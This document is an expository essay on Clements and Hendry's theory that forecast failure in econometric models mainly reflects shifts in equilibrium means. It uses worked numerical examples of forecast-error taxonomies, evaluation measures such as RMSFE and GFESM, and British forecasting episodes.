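# Forecast failure as a sign of structural change: Clements and Hendry on forecasting in nonstationary economies

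## Economic forecasts, models and structural breaks

Economic forecasters predict quantities such as inflation, output and unemployment. Central banks consider where inflation will be in a year or two when they set interest rates, and finance ministries plan taxes and spending around growth forecasts. Many of these forecasts come from econometric models, which are systems of equations with coefficients estimated from past data. Such models can forecast fairly well for years and then be wrong for several quarters in a row. Clements and Hendry's *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (2008) opens with British forecasters' failure to foresee the combination of high inflation and stagnant output in the 1970s, the surge in consumer spending in the 1980s, and the severity of the slump in the early 1990s.

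Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a theory of why this happens. Hendry is an econometrician at Nuffield College, Oxford. Clements was at the University of Warwick when they wrote their main books, and later moved to Henley Business School at the University of Reading. Their main conclusion is that most sudden failures come from location shifts, which are changes in the long-run average to which a variable tends to return. If they are right, an observer can sometimes infer from a run of bad forecasts that the economy has changed. The inference is risky because forecasts also fail through chance, faulty data and ordinary uncertainty, and some large changes barely affect forecasts.

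### The mechanism, the model and the forecast

Published economic figures come from a process in which households spend, firms set prices, governments change taxes, and statisticians add up the results. Econometricians call this the data generating process, or DGP. Nobody observes all of it. Hendry dismisses some people's claim that economic data have no DGP, telling his interviewer in Ericsson's *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice* (2016) that some process must be generating the data.

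A model is a simplified stand-in for the DGP. Its equations combine fixed terms such as averages and trends, variables such as income or prices whose future values nobody knows yet, and errors that absorb whatever the rest leaves out. The smallest useful example has a single variable:

y(t) = m + 0.5[y(t−1) − m] + e(t)

Here y(t) is the value of the variable in period t. It might be the gap, in percentage points, between inflation and a central bank's target. The letter m stands for the equilibrium mean, the long-run average to which y tends to return, and its value to begin with is 0. The last term, e(t), is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, drawn afresh each period. Subtracting y(t−1) from both sides gives the same equation in another form:

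y(t) − y(t−1) = −0.5[y(t−1) − m] + e(t)

In each period, y closes half of its distance from m, and a new shock moves it. Econometricians call this an equilibrium-correction model. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, uses a system of many variables with the same structure.

Suppose a forecaster uses data for periods 1 to 100, the estimation sample, to estimate m and the coefficient 0.5. Suppose too that m is 0, the latest value, y(100), is 2, and the estimates are exactly right, which never happens in practice. Period 100 is the forecast origin. The shock in period 101 is unknown but averages zero, so the forecast for that period is 0 + 0.5 × (2 − 0) = 1. Applying the same step to this forecast gives 0.5 for period 102, a horizon of two periods. Forecasts from this model always move back towards m as the horizon lengthens, and ten periods ahead the forecast is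 about 0.002.

If y(101) is 1.6, the forecast error, outcome minus forecast, is 0.6. The error comes entirely from the shock, so one-step errors have a standard deviation of 1. Two-step errors contain the second shock plus half of the first, so their variance is 1 + 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 1.12. At long horizons the standard deviation levels off at about 1.15. The forecaster can therefore state in advance how large the errors should be, and without such a benchmark nobody could tell that forecasts had become worse.

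The usual summary of actual errors is the root mean square forecast error (RMSFE), the square root of the average squared error. Errors of 0.6, −1.2 and 0.3 give an RMSFE of 0.79. This is below 1, but three errors are too few to support any conclusion. Over a long run of one-step forecasts, the RMSFE would settle near 1.

The example leaves out two sources of error that real forecasters face. They have to estimate m and the other coefficients from limited data, which adds some error. The figure for the forecast origin is also often a first estimate that statisticians later revise. If the first release put y(100) at 2 but the true value was 3, the forecast would be 1 instead of 1.5, half a point too low even though nothing in the economy had changed.

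### Stochastic trends and structural breaks

A variable is stationary if its distribution stays the same over time. The running example is stationary as long as m, the coefficient 0.5 and the size of the shocks do not change. Few economic series are stationary. Many economists use "nonstationary" only for series with stochastic trends, but Clements and Hendry also use it for series with structural breaks.

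Replacing the 0.5 in the example with 1 gives a stochastic trend. The mean m cancels, leaving y(t) = y(t−1) + e(t), a random walk. Shocks never fade, and the variable has no average to return to. From an origin of 2, the forecast is 2 at every horizon, but its uncertainty grows rapidly. Sixteen periods ahead, the errors have a standard deviation of 4, against 1.15 in the original example. In *Seeing into the Future*, Castle and Hendry chart forecasts for the logarithm of GDP from 1990 to 2030, comparing a model with a stochastic trend to one with a fixed straight-line trend. The central forecasts nearly coincide, but the stochastic trend has a far wider band of uncertainty. A large forecast error several years ahead is therefore unremarkable for such a series, because shocks accumulate even when the process generating the data stays the same.

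Econometricians have two good tools for stochastic trends. One is differencing, which means modelling the change from one period to the next instead of the level. The change in a random walk is just the latest shock, which is stationary. The other is cointegration, which applies when several series have stochastic trends but move together over time. Household spending and income may each follow a stochastic trend, but spending cannot drift away from income indefinitely, so their ratio may hover around a stable average. Clive Granger, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2003, worked out the theory after an argument with Hendry at a conference in 1975. Hendry had said that the difference between two such trending series could be stationary. Granger recalled in his Nobel lecture that he tried to disprove this and ended up proving it.

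A structural break is a change in one or more parameters of the DGP itself. In the running example, m might jump to a new value, or the 0.5 might become 0.8. Clements and Hendry's British examples of events that can cause breaks include the abolition of exchange controls, privatisation, entry into the European Union and war.

Neither differencing nor cointegration makes a series with breaks stationary. Hendry and Clements (2001) show algebraically in *Economic Forecasting* that if a variable's mean steps up once and stays up, differencing turns the step into a single spike. This helps forecasters after the break, but the spike remains, and they could not have foreseen its date or size. A shift in a variable's average growth rate is still a step after differencing. Cointegration cancels the trends that the series share and leaves a combination with an equilibrium mean, but a break can move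 that mean. Something like this happened in Britain after the Building Societies Act of 1986 made credit easier to get. Consumers borrowed heavily, and by Hendry's account they spent more than their incomes for about three years. The Treasury's models assumed the old relation between spending and income, so they forecast a return to a balance that no longer existed.

### A record that needed explaining

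Econometric models often failed to forecast better than formulas that only extrapolate a series from its own past. This was puzzling because the models contain more information, including other variables and economic theory about how they affect one another. Clements and Hendry set out to explain why it happened.

*The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States* (Cooper 1972) is one of the more careful early comparisons. Ronald Cooper re-estimated seven models on a common set of data and compared them with a mechanical rule that contained no economics. The rule beat the models on about 30 per cent of the items on the expenditure side of the national accounts, about 90 per cent on the income side, and nearly all price indices and financial variables. In the summary table, it beat every model for 18 of 33 variables over the forecast period. One model gave the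 best forecasts of real national product, and others did best on inventories and imports. Cooper compared only the equations, leaving out the judgmental adjustments that forecasters make in practice.

Other comparisons gave the same result. Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, tested one of the largest models of the day, and Hendry cites the paper as showing that single-variable formulas could forecast more accurately. Three decades after Cooper's study, Atkeson and Ohanian, in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, examined 15 years of US inflation forecasts based on the link between inflation and unemployment, including the Federal Reserve Board's own. None was more accurate than the forecast that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year.

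Models have not always forecast worse than simpler methods. Hendry and Clements cite a 1989 survey of British evidence by Kenneth Wallis, which found that published model forecasts generally did better than their time-series rivals, though published forecasts often include a forecaster's adjustments. They also cite work by James Stock and Mark Watson in which no-change forecasts did relatively poorly. The puzzle is why models with so much more information to draw on still did worse so often.

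Cooper tested whether each equation had stayed the same between the estimation sample and the forecast period, and concluded that the models were in general structurally unstable. This instability could only partly explain the forecasting results. The mechanical rule beat the models on almost all the price variables, even though most of the price equations passed the stability test, and the models did best against the rule on spending, where most of the equations failed. Cooper suggested that some of the tests may have been wrong, and that they ignored the links between equations. Even so, saying that the economy changed is not enough to explain forecast failure without identifying which changes damage forecasts.

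Hendry had met the problem as a doctoral student at the London School of Economics. Late in 1967 he forecast British consumer spending for the first two quarters of 1968, and his forecasts were badly wrong. People rushed to buy durable goods because the Chancellor had threatened to raise purchase tax, and spending fell after he raised it. Hendry's model included neither the threat nor the tax. In 1991 a parliamentary committee investigating the Treasury's poor forecasts made him an adviser, and he read dozens of attempts to work out what had gone wrong. He told Ericsson that he found "almost no theory of economic forecasting" that suited economies with intermittent breaks.

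Clements and Hendry's *Forecasting Economic Time Series* (1998) formally analyses forecasting with models of unknown form in an evolving economy. Their *Forecasting Non-Stationary Economic Time Series* (1999) traces systematic forecast failure mainly to shifts in the fixed terms of the equations. Hendry later worked with Jennifer Castle and Jurgen Doornik on detecting breaks and forecasting after them, and with Grayham Mizon on how breaks affect economic theories in which people form expectations about the future.

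### The older theory and its replacement

The textbook theory of the time, which Hendry and Clements trace to Lawrence Klein's work of 1971, assumed that the model is a good representation of the economy and that the economy's structure will stay much the same. Trygve Haavelmo, a founder of econometrics, had stated the condition more formally in 1944. *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* (Hendry, 2005) quotes the passage in which he requires that the probability law of the observed data be enough to determine the joint probability law of past and future data. If this holds, anyone who knows how the sample behaves also knows how future data will behave, apart from shocks.

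Under these assumptions the puzzle should not arise. In the running example, the forecast of 1 is the conditional expectation, the average of all the values that y(101) could take given that y(100) is 2. No other rule that uses the same information has a smaller mean square error. For example, the rule that next period's value will equal this period's has an RMSFE of about 1.15, compared with 1 for the model, so the model must be more accurate over a long enough series of forecasts.

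Clements and Hendry instead assumed that models are simplified and wrong in many ways, and that economies both evolve and suddenly shift. Under these assumptions, the older theorems no longer hold, and the practical advice based on those theorems changes too.

| Question | Good model, stable economy | Wrong model, shifting economy |
|---|---|---|
| Which model forecasts best? | The one that best describes the past | Not necessarily that one |
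| Does it help to average the forecasts of several models? | No, the best model makes the others redundant | It can, because their biases may offset one another |
| Does a forecaster's judgment help? | Only with advance news, such as a coming tax change or strike | It can, by correcting for recent errors |
| Are near forecasts more accurate than distant ones? | Yes | Not always |
| Does the model's past fit show how uncertain its forecasts are? | Yes | It can be seriously misleading |

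Hendry and Clements argue that the assumptions in the right-hand column match the forecasting record and those in the left-hand column do not. They concede that this match does not by itself exclude other explanations. Their theory can be tested because they divide forecast error into nine possible sources and work out how each would affect forecasts. Most turn out to do limited harm, a result that simulations and data could have contradicted. Without this step, a sceptic could object that the assumptions would match almost any record, since a theory in which every model is wrong and anything may shift seems to rule out nothing.

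## What counts as forecast failure

Clements and Hendry claim that location shifts cause most forecast failures, so they needed a definition of failure that does not mention shifts. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) defines it as a significant deterioration in forecast performance relative to the anticipated outcome. *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (Hendry, 2000) adds that what people anticipate usually depends on the model's past performance. That can mean how closely the model fitted the estimation sample or how accurate its earlier forecasts were.

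"Significant" has its statistical meaning here, so the deterioration has to be larger than chance would often produce. In the running example, one-step errors have a standard deviation of 1. If nothing has changed, the RMSFE over the next 20 forecasts will still exceed 1.25 about one time in 20. A forecaster who uses that threshold would diagnose failure at an RMSFE of 1.3 but not at 1.1, and would get a false alarm for about one unchanged model in 20. With only three forecasts, the threshold for the same false alarm rate rises to 1.61, so a short run of forecasts has to be worse to count as failure.

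Clements and Hendry distinguish ex ante forecast failure from ex post predictive failure. Ex ante failure is seen before anyone knows its cause. For example, forecasts that start from a wrong first estimate of last quarter's GDP can miss badly, yet the model may fit well once statisticians revise the figure. Ex post failure means that the model's parameters still prove not to be constant when tested against all the data now available. It is the better evidence of structural change because it remains after the data are corrected.

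### Bad forecasts that are not failures

Some variables are always hard to forecast. Hendry gives the example of share prices, where the change from one period to the next may be unpredictable even though the latest price is a reasonable guide to the next one. Forecasts of the change are then poor, but this is not forecast failure, because they are no worse than before. A model of unemployment whose RMSFE rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points has failed, if there are enough forecasts to rule out chance, even though its errors are still small and many users would be content with it.

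Losing to a rival is also different from failing. In the running example, the no-change rule will keep losing to the model but never fail, because its errors were just as large in the past. A model can also fail and remain the best available, if the same event raises its rivals' errors more. Ericsson (1991), in *Parameter Constancy, Mean Square Forecast Errors, and Measuring Forecast Performance*, argues that constant parameters and a low mean square error are separate criteria, and that good forecasting requires both but is not guaranteed by them. Much of the early evidence against econometric models, including Cooper's comparison with a mechanical rule, shows only that the models lost, not that they forecast worse than their own fit implied.

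Forecast failure is specific to a model and the variable it forecasts, and a severe recession need not cause it in every case. British GDP fell by about 6 per cent in 2008–9, and Castle and colleagues found significant failure in standard models of GDP growth. They found none in forecasts of annual unemployment for 2009–14 with any of their methods. Unemployment rose only from 5.5 to 8 per cent, whereas a 2 per cent fall in GDP in the early 1990s had raised it from 7 to 10 per cent. A model that linked unemployment to GDP growth forecast a large rise that did not happen, while one that linked it to the gap between the real interest rate and growth did far better, because the Bank of England had cut interest rates drastically. Someone who saw only the second model's forecasts would have had little reason to suspect that anything unusual had happened to the economy.

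Single large misses are common even when nothing has changed. If the shocks in the running example follow a normal distribution, about one error in 22 is larger than 2 in either direction. A forecaster who makes 40 one-step forecasts, or ten years of quarterly forecasts, has about an 84 per cent chance of at least one such miss. Hendry and Mizon, in *Reformulating Empirical Macro-econometric Modelling*, therefore reserve the term "systematic failure" for repeated mis-forecasting. A single error can still be significant if it is enormous. An error of 5 in this example would almost never occur by chance. But such an error does not show whether the economy changed permanently, suffered a passing shock or was badly measured.

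### Larger errors and runs of errors at long horizons

Forecast errors ordinarily grow with the horizon, so forecasts for next year are usually less accurate than forecasts for next quarter. In the running example, the error variance rises from 1 at one step to 1.25 at two steps and 1.33 at four. The four-step error contains four shocks with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights.

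By Hendry's formula, with 100 observations and a latest value of 2, the forecaster's uncertainty about the coefficient of 0.5 adds a further 0.03 to the variance at one and two steps and less than 0.01 at four. The variance grows much faster for a random walk, where it is 1, 2 and 4 at the same horizons. A fair check for failure therefore compares four-step errors with earlier four-step errors. Comparing them with the model's one-step fit would make almost any model of a trending variable appear to fail.

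Even when the model is exactly right, a single shock can also push several long-horizon errors in a row in the same direction. Suppose the forecaster makes a four-step forecast every period, and a shock of 3 hits in period 102. The forecasts for periods 102, 103, 104 and 105 were all made before the shock, so it adds 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 to their errors. The forecast for period 106 is made in period 102, when the forecaster can already see the shock, so the shock adds nothing to its error.

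Hendry and Martinez (2016) point out in *Evaluating Multi-Step System Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations* that even the smallest possible multi-step errors from a dynamic model are moving averages of shocks. Neighbouring errors share some shocks, so they are correlated. In the running example, the correlation is 0.4 for two-step errors and 0.49 for four-step errors. For four-step forecasts of a random walk, it is 0.75, and neighbouring errors have the same sign about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for independent errors.

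If a model is right, the probability that six one-step errors in a row have the same sign is 1 in 32, so such a run is some evidence against the model. Six overlapping year-ahead errors with the same sign are much weaker evidence, because they may come from two or three shocks. Anyone judging a forecasting record therefore has to use one-step errors, keep only forecasts that do not overlap, or use a test that allows for the correlation between overlapping errors.

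### Why a wrong model need not fail

All economic models leave things out, but Castle and colleagues argue that these omissions cannot fully explain forecast failure. Their algebra covers any number of variables, but two are enough to follow it.

Suppose that the growth of consumer spending, y, depends on the previous quarter's growth in income, a, and in credit, c:

y(t) = 1 + 0.5a(t−1) + 0.5c(t−1) + e(t)

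Income growth averages 2 and credit growth averages 4, so y averages 4. Credit growth has a standard deviation of 2, and the shock e has a standard deviation of 1. For simplicity, income and credit growth are uncorrelated. The forecaster does not know that credit matters, so they estimate an equation with only an intercept and income growth.

1. The world is stationary, so the averages, the variability and the correlations of all these variables are the same in the forecast period as in the estimation sample.
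2. Credit contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2 to spending growth on average. Estimation sets the intercept so that the equation's errors average zero, which makes the intercept 3 instead of 1. The intercept has absorbed the average effect of credit.
3. The part of credit's effect that remains outside the equation is 0.5[c(t−1) − 4], which averages zero. It ends up in the equation's errors and raises their standard deviation from 1 to 1.41. The forecaster can see this figure in the sample, though not the reason for it.
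4. Credit growth still averages 4 in the forecast period and varies as much as before. The forecast errors therefore average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.41.
5. A check for failure compares the forecast errors with the in-sample figure of 1.41, and finds no deterioration.

Omitting credit makes the forecasts less accurate in every period, since a rival who knew about credit would have an RMSFE of 1, but the model's fit already reflected that loss. If income and credit growth were correlated, the coefficient on income would capture part of the effect of credit, and the forecasts would still work as long as the two kept moving together. Leaving out a variable can even improve forecasts if its true effect is close to zero, because estimating a tiny coefficient may add more error than it removes.

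Hendry and Mizon trace the general result to work by Preston Miller in 1978. Under stationarity, an incorrect model will on average forecast within its anticipated tolerances, if the forecaster has calculated them correctly. Because this holds only on average, a particular run of forecasts can still miss. If credit growth is at 8 when the forecast period begins and takes a year to come back to 4, the forecasts will be too low for several quarters. Such episodes are consistent with the theorem as long as similar ones occurred in the sample and contributed to the 1.41. A short sample may not contain any, in which case its fit will understate the forecast errors to expect.

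Similar reasoning rules out several other suspected causes of forecast failure. In Hendry's regression example, estimating k coefficients from T observations multiplies the one-step error variance by roughly 1 + k/T, so estimating ten coefficients from 100 observations adds about 10 per cent. High correlation between the explanatory variables doesn't change this figure as long as the correlation lasts. If the pattern of correlation changes, forecasts can become less accurate, and Hendry gives a case in which such a change doubles the error variance although the equation itself stays the same. Modellers are also commonly suspected of searching through many specifications and picking one that fits the past too well. In simulations for *Modelling methodology and forecast failure* (2002), Clements and Hendry found little sign that systematic model selection caused significant overfitting, or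 that it made tests indicate failure much more often than they should.

The argument has exceptions, one of which concerns the tolerances. Suppose a forecaster in the running example ignores the previous value of y and always forecasts the mean. The errors have a standard deviation of 1.15 both in the sample and afterwards, so the forecasts do not deteriorate, but each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next. The usual formula for the standard error of an average is valid only for independent errors, and over a long run of these forecasts it gives a figure that is too small by a factor of about 1.7. A test of whether the errors average zero would then raise a false alarm about 26 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent. Castle and colleagues cite a 1982 paper by Corsi, Pollock and Prakken that shows this kind of excess rejection in tests of constant parameters. The standard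 remedy is to add earlier values of the variables to the model until the errors are no longer correlated, which makes the tolerances about right even though the model may still be wrong.

Castle and colleagues also make an exception for models without an intercept. Such a model has no term to absorb the average effect of what it leaves out, so its forecasts are biased. In a stationary world the sample shows the same bias, and a forecaster who measures fit by the average squared error will see it. Many of these models already fit the sample poorly, so it would be misleading to call every such case a forecast failure.

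An omitted trend is more serious. Suppose a variable rises steadily by 0.1 per period, with shocks of standard deviation 1, and the forecaster uses its average over 100 periods as the forecast. The typical in-sample error is about 3, and the RMSFE over the next 20 periods is about 6. The forecasts have failed even though no parameter of the DGP has changed. Clements and Hendry rank wrong fixed terms in the model as the next most important cause of failure after shifts in those terms. An observer therefore has to check that the model could follow the variable's ordinary trend before treating a failure as evidence of a structural break.

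Conversely, chance aside, a forecast fails only if the model is wrong. A model that matched the DGP at every date, including dates after the forecast origin, would change whenever the economy changed. Matching the DGP only up to the forecast origin is not enough to prevent failure, because the DGP may change afterward. A failure therefore proves that the model was wrong somewhere, but forecasters already knew that. They want to know why an error that had been harmless for years stopped being harmless. In a stationary world, a correctly calculated benchmark rules out most answers other than chance. In the spending example, a rise in average credit growth from 4 to 6 would make each quarter's forecast 1 point too low on average.

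### The choice of yardstick

How good a forecast looks can depend on how the forecaster expresses the variable. Clements and Hendry (1993) showed in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors* that one method can have the lowest MSFE for a variable's level but not for its changes, even though the levels and changes contain the same information. In an invented example, an index stands at 100 and two people forecast it for the next two periods.

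| | Period 1 | Period 2 | RMSFE for the level | RMSFE for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 102 | 104 | | |
| Anna's forecast | 101 | 103 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Ben's forecast | 101.2 | 104.8 | 0.80 | 1.26 |

Ben's forecasts are closer to the level of the index in both periods. Anna's are too low by the same amount each time, so she gets the second period's change exactly right, while Ben forecasts a rise of 3.6 when the index rises by 2. Both rankings are correct, one for levels and the other for changes. Someone who cares about inflation may prefer Anna's forecasts, while someone with a contract tied to the price level may prefer Ben's.

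The reversal can happen only when forecasting at least two periods ahead. One period ahead, the forecaster already knows the current level, so the error in the level is also the error in the change. Castle and colleagues present a comparison of 13 ways of forecasting British growth in 2008–11 one quarter ahead as a case of rankings that vary with the transformation. The rule that growth will stay the same came ninth for annual growth and fifth for quarterly growth, and the winner changed too. But they re-estimated the models and redefined the rules for each measure, so the two rankings are of different forecasts.

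The choice between levels and growth rates also affects the diagnosis of forecast failure. Suppose prices jump unexpectedly by 3 per cent just after a forecaster has published forecasts for the next four quarters, and then rise at the forecast rate. All four forecasts of the price level will be about 3 per cent too low, but only the first quarter's inflation forecast will be wrong. The same jump therefore looks like a systematic failure in levels but a single miss in growth rates.

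Clements and Hendry's 1993 alternative was the generalised forecast-error second moment, or GFESM, which gives the same answer for levels and changes. It takes account of how errors at different horizons move together. For one variable and two horizons, with u1 and u2 as the one-step and two-step errors from the same origin, it is:

GFESM = (average of u1²) × (average of u2²) − (average of u1 × u2)²

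For the correct model in the running example, this is 1 × 1.25 − 0.5² = 1. Expressing the forecasts as changes replaces u2 with u2 − u1. The variance of the new term is again 1.25 and its average product with u1 is −0.5, so the result is still 1. Lower scores are better, and the no-change rule scores 1.67 either way. With more variables or horizons, the GFESM is the determinant of the matrix of average squares and products of all the errors.

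The *Journal of Forecasting* published the proposal alongside a commentary by Baillie, Diebold and colleagues (1993), whose twelve contributors included Robert Engle and Clive Granger. Engle objected that the measure gives too much weight to one-step errors. Hendry and Martinez concede that if the forecaster knows the true coefficients, one-step errors alone determine the ranking at all horizons. They reply that this fails when the forecaster must estimate the coefficients or when the variance of the shocks changes. They add that when everything is known, the ordinary sum of squared errors also depends on the one-step errors.

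Granger's practical objection was that the GFESM is zero unless there are at least as many forecast origins as variables multiplied by horizons. Anna and Ben each forecast two horizons from one origin, so both score zero and the GFESM cannot rank them. Evaluating forecasts of three variables up to eight quarters ahead would require 24 origins, or six years of quarterly forecasts. Hendry and Martinez developed a way to estimate the matrix with fewer origins, and in their simulations it usually ranked the forecasts correctly.

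Armstrong and Fildes (1995), in *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, argued that Clements and Hendry had neglected other criteria for a good measure, that the link between their simulations and real data was unclear, and that earlier empirical work had already shown mean square error to be a bad starting point. Hendry grants that invariance "is not compelling" and that forecasters often report several measures. His concession seems right for users who know which variable they care about. But in macroeconomics people rarely know exactly how much harm a forecast error will do, so a ranking of forecasts that reverses between levels and growth rates is a reason for caution.

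Martinez (2017), in *Testing for Differences in Path Forecast Accuracy*, later used the GFESM specifically to measure how well a forecaster predicts the whole path of the economy over several quarters. In his simulations, a test based on it was better than existing tests at detecting differences in the variability and dynamics of errors, but worse at detecting differences in bias. This is a weakness for diagnosing forecast failure, because a model that keeps returning to an outdated mean produces biased forecasts.

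## Why shifts in the long-run mean make forecasts fail

Suppose the equilibrium mean m in the running example moves from 0 to 4 just after the forecaster makes a set of forecasts in period 100. If y is the gap between inflation and its target, inflation will now tend to settle 4 points above target. The coefficient of 0.5 and the size of the shocks stay the same. Since y(100) is 2, the model forecasts 1 for period 101. But y now moves halfway toward 4 instead of halfway toward 0, so the outcome averages 3.

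| Horizon | Forecast | Average outcome | Mean error | MSFE without the shift | MSFE with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 10.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 3.875 | 3.75 | 1.33 | 15.4 |

The mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is the square of the mean error plus the variance of the accumulated shocks. The shift does not change that variance, so it raises the MSFE only through bias. At horizon h the mean error is (1 − 0.5ʰ) × 4, whatever the value of y at the forecast origin. It approaches 4 as the horizon lengthens, because the forecasts approach 0 while the outcomes approach 4 on average.

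The forecast errors do not shrink over time. With m at 4, the equation for y becomes y(t) = 2 + 0.5y(t−1) + e(t), while the model still forecasts 0.5y(t−1). The one-step error is therefore 2 + e(t) in every period after the shift until someone changes the model. About 98 per cent of these errors are positive. Half of them are larger than 2, whereas before the shift only about one in 44 was. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, derive the same persistence for a system of many variables.

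The one-step error depends on both the size of the shift and how fast the variable adjusts. If the coefficient were 0.9 instead of 0.5, y would close only a tenth of its distance from the mean each period. The same shift in the mean from 0 to 4 would then give a mean one-step error of 0.4, which is easy to mistake for chance, and a mean four-step error of about 1.4.

Castle and colleagues point out that shifts may also take time to complete. If m rose by 1 in each of four periods, the mean one-step errors in the running example would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, consider a sudden shift the most likely cause of a run of growing one-step errors with the same sign.

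### Splitting an error into its sources

Estimation error and faulty data can also affect a forecast, so a large error could have several causes at once. Clements and Hendry's forecast-error taxonomy breaks the error algebraically into parts, each with its own cause.

The one-variable case needs some notation. Let b be the slope, which is 0.5 in the running example and governs the dynamics, meaning how y moves from one period to the next. The true mean and slope are m and b up to period 100, and m′ and b′ afterwards. The forecaster's estimates are m̂ and b̂. Over many samples of the same length these estimates would average m̄ and b̄, which can differ from m and b if the model is misspecified. Finally, ŷ(100) is the first published figure for y(100). The outcome and the forecast are then:

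y(101) = m′ + b′[y(100) − m′] + e(101)

forecast = m̂ + b̂[ŷ(100) − m̂]

We can separate the causes of the error by starting with the outcome without its shock and replacing one quantity at a time until we reach the forecast. Replacing m′ with m changes m′ + b′[y(100) − m′] into m + b′[y(100) − m]. This removes (1 − b′)(m′ − m), the part of the error that comes from the change in the mean. Replacing b′ with b then removes (b′ − b)[y(100) − m], the part that comes from the change in the dynamics. The remaining replacements, in order, are m̄ for m, b̄ for b, m̂ for m̄, b̂ for b̄, and ŷ(100) for y(100).

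Suppose all the parts of the forecast error are present at once. The mean moves from 0 to 4 and the slope from 0.5 to 0.6. Misspecification makes the estimates average 0.2 for the mean and 0.55 for the slope, and this sample gives 0.3 and 0.5. The first release gives y(100) as 1.5, but its true value is 2. With a shock of 0.3, the outcome is 3.1 and the forecast is 0.9, so the error is 2.2.

| Source of error | Expression | Size here | Zero on average? |
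|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean | (1 − b′)(m′ − m) | 1.600 | No |
| Change in the dynamics | (b′ − b)[y(100) − m] | 0.200 | Yes |
| Misspecified mean | (1 − b)(m − m̄) | −0.100 | If the model captures the sample's mean |
| Misspecified dynamics | (b − b̄)[y(100) − m̄] | −0.090 | If the model captures the sample's mean |
| Estimation of the mean | (1 − b̄)(m̄ − m̂) | −0.045 | Yes |
| Estimation of the dynamics | (b̄ − b̂)[y(100) − m̂] | 0.085 | Very nearly |
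| Error in the forecast origin | b̂[y(100) − ŷ(100)] | 0.250 | If first releases are right on average |
| Shock | e(101) | 0.300 | Yes |

Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, give a very similar breakdown, with the average and variance of each part. They list omitted variables separately. Other papers merge or split the entries differently, so the number of sources varies from paper to paper.

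### Why the change in the mean is left

A source of error that averages zero makes forecasts less accurate but doesn't push them in one direction. The change in the dynamics is one such source. It multiplies y(100) − m, which averages zero because y fluctuates around m before the break. A rise in the slope makes the forecast too low if the origin is above the mean and too high if it is below. The same reasoning applies to misspecified dynamics and nearly applies to errors in estimating the slope. Hendry notes that even a biased estimate of the slope does not bias the forecasts if the shocks have a symmetric distribution.

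Estimating the mean also causes no error on average across many samples, but a forecaster has only one. If m̂ is too high in that sample, every forecast from the model is too high. With 100 observations in the running example, m̂ has a standard error of about 0.2, and half of any error in m̂ enters a one-step forecast. The typical bias is therefore about 0.1, which is small compared with the bias of 2 from the shift. But if the sample is short or the slope is close to 1, the estimate could be far from the true mean by chance.

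Errors in the data at the forecast origin can bias forecasts if first releases are systematically too high or too low. Hendry rules out this source of bias by using corrected data and considering only ex post failure. He rules out a misspecified mean by assuming that the modeller has tested the model against the sample and estimated the intercept freely, so that the intercept absorbs the average effect of any omissions. The main remaining source of systematic error is the change in the equilibrium mean.

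This argument works by elimination, so it holds only if its conditions do. If a modeller overlooked a shift in the middle of the sample, the model's mean would be misspecified, and its forecasts could be biased without any new change in the economy. I think the result is also partly true by definition, since forecasts can hardly be wrong on average unless some average is wrong. But the algebra also implies that large changes in slopes need not produce systematic errors, which was far from obvious to economists who blamed changed behaviour for their models' failures.

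### Several variables at once

In his 2000 paper Hendry works out the taxonomy for a vector autoregression, or VAR, in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables. The derivation follows the same steps. The slope b becomes a matrix B, with one row of coefficients for each variable, and m becomes a list of means. Applying the equation h times gives:

y(T+h) = m′ + B′ʰ[y(T) − m′] + accumulated shocks

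Here T is the forecast origin. Replacing the ingredients one at a time gives the same sources of error as before, with powers of the matrices in place of the slopes. The change in the mean contributes (I − B′ʰ)(m′ − m), where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The change in the dynamics contributes (B′ʰ − Bʰ)[y(T) − m], which still averages zero. The shock becomes a sum of h shocks, which also averages zero but has a variance that grows with the horizon.

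Hendry works with variables that are stationary before the break, using differencing and cointegration to remove any stochastic trends. A location shift can therefore be a change in an average growth rate or in the normal value of a ratio, such as spending to income.

With several variables, a shift in the mean of one can later shift the mean of another. Suppose inflation depends on its own previous value with a coefficient of 0.5 and on the previous period's import price growth with a coefficient of 0.2. Import price growth depends only on its own previous value, also with a coefficient of 0.5. Both variables are measured as deviations from their old means. If average import price growth rises by 2, average inflation eventually rises by 0.8.

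| Horizon | Mean error for import price growth | Mean error for inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.55 |

The shift does not affect one-step inflation forecasts in this case, because the inflation equation is unchanged and the forecaster already knows last period's import prices. Longer forecasts are too low because they rely on forecasts of import prices that return to the old mean. A forecaster who checked only the one-step inflation errors would therefore miss the shift in import prices.

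### Correction towards the old mean

Equilibrium-correction models are especially vulnerable to location shifts because they keep pulling forecasts towards the old mean, even when the data repeatedly depart from it. In a 2012 paper, Hendry and Mizon estimated an equation for British GDP growth at an annual rate, using data from 1989 to 2007. It forecasts growth of 1.2 per cent plus 0.537 times the latest growth rate, which implies an equilibrium mean of about 2.6 per cent. If output had just shrunk at a rate of 6 per cent, the equation would forecast a fall of 2 per cent, and if output had shrunk at 2 per cent, it would forecast slight growth. The equation fitted its sample well, but its forecasts failed in the financial crisis.

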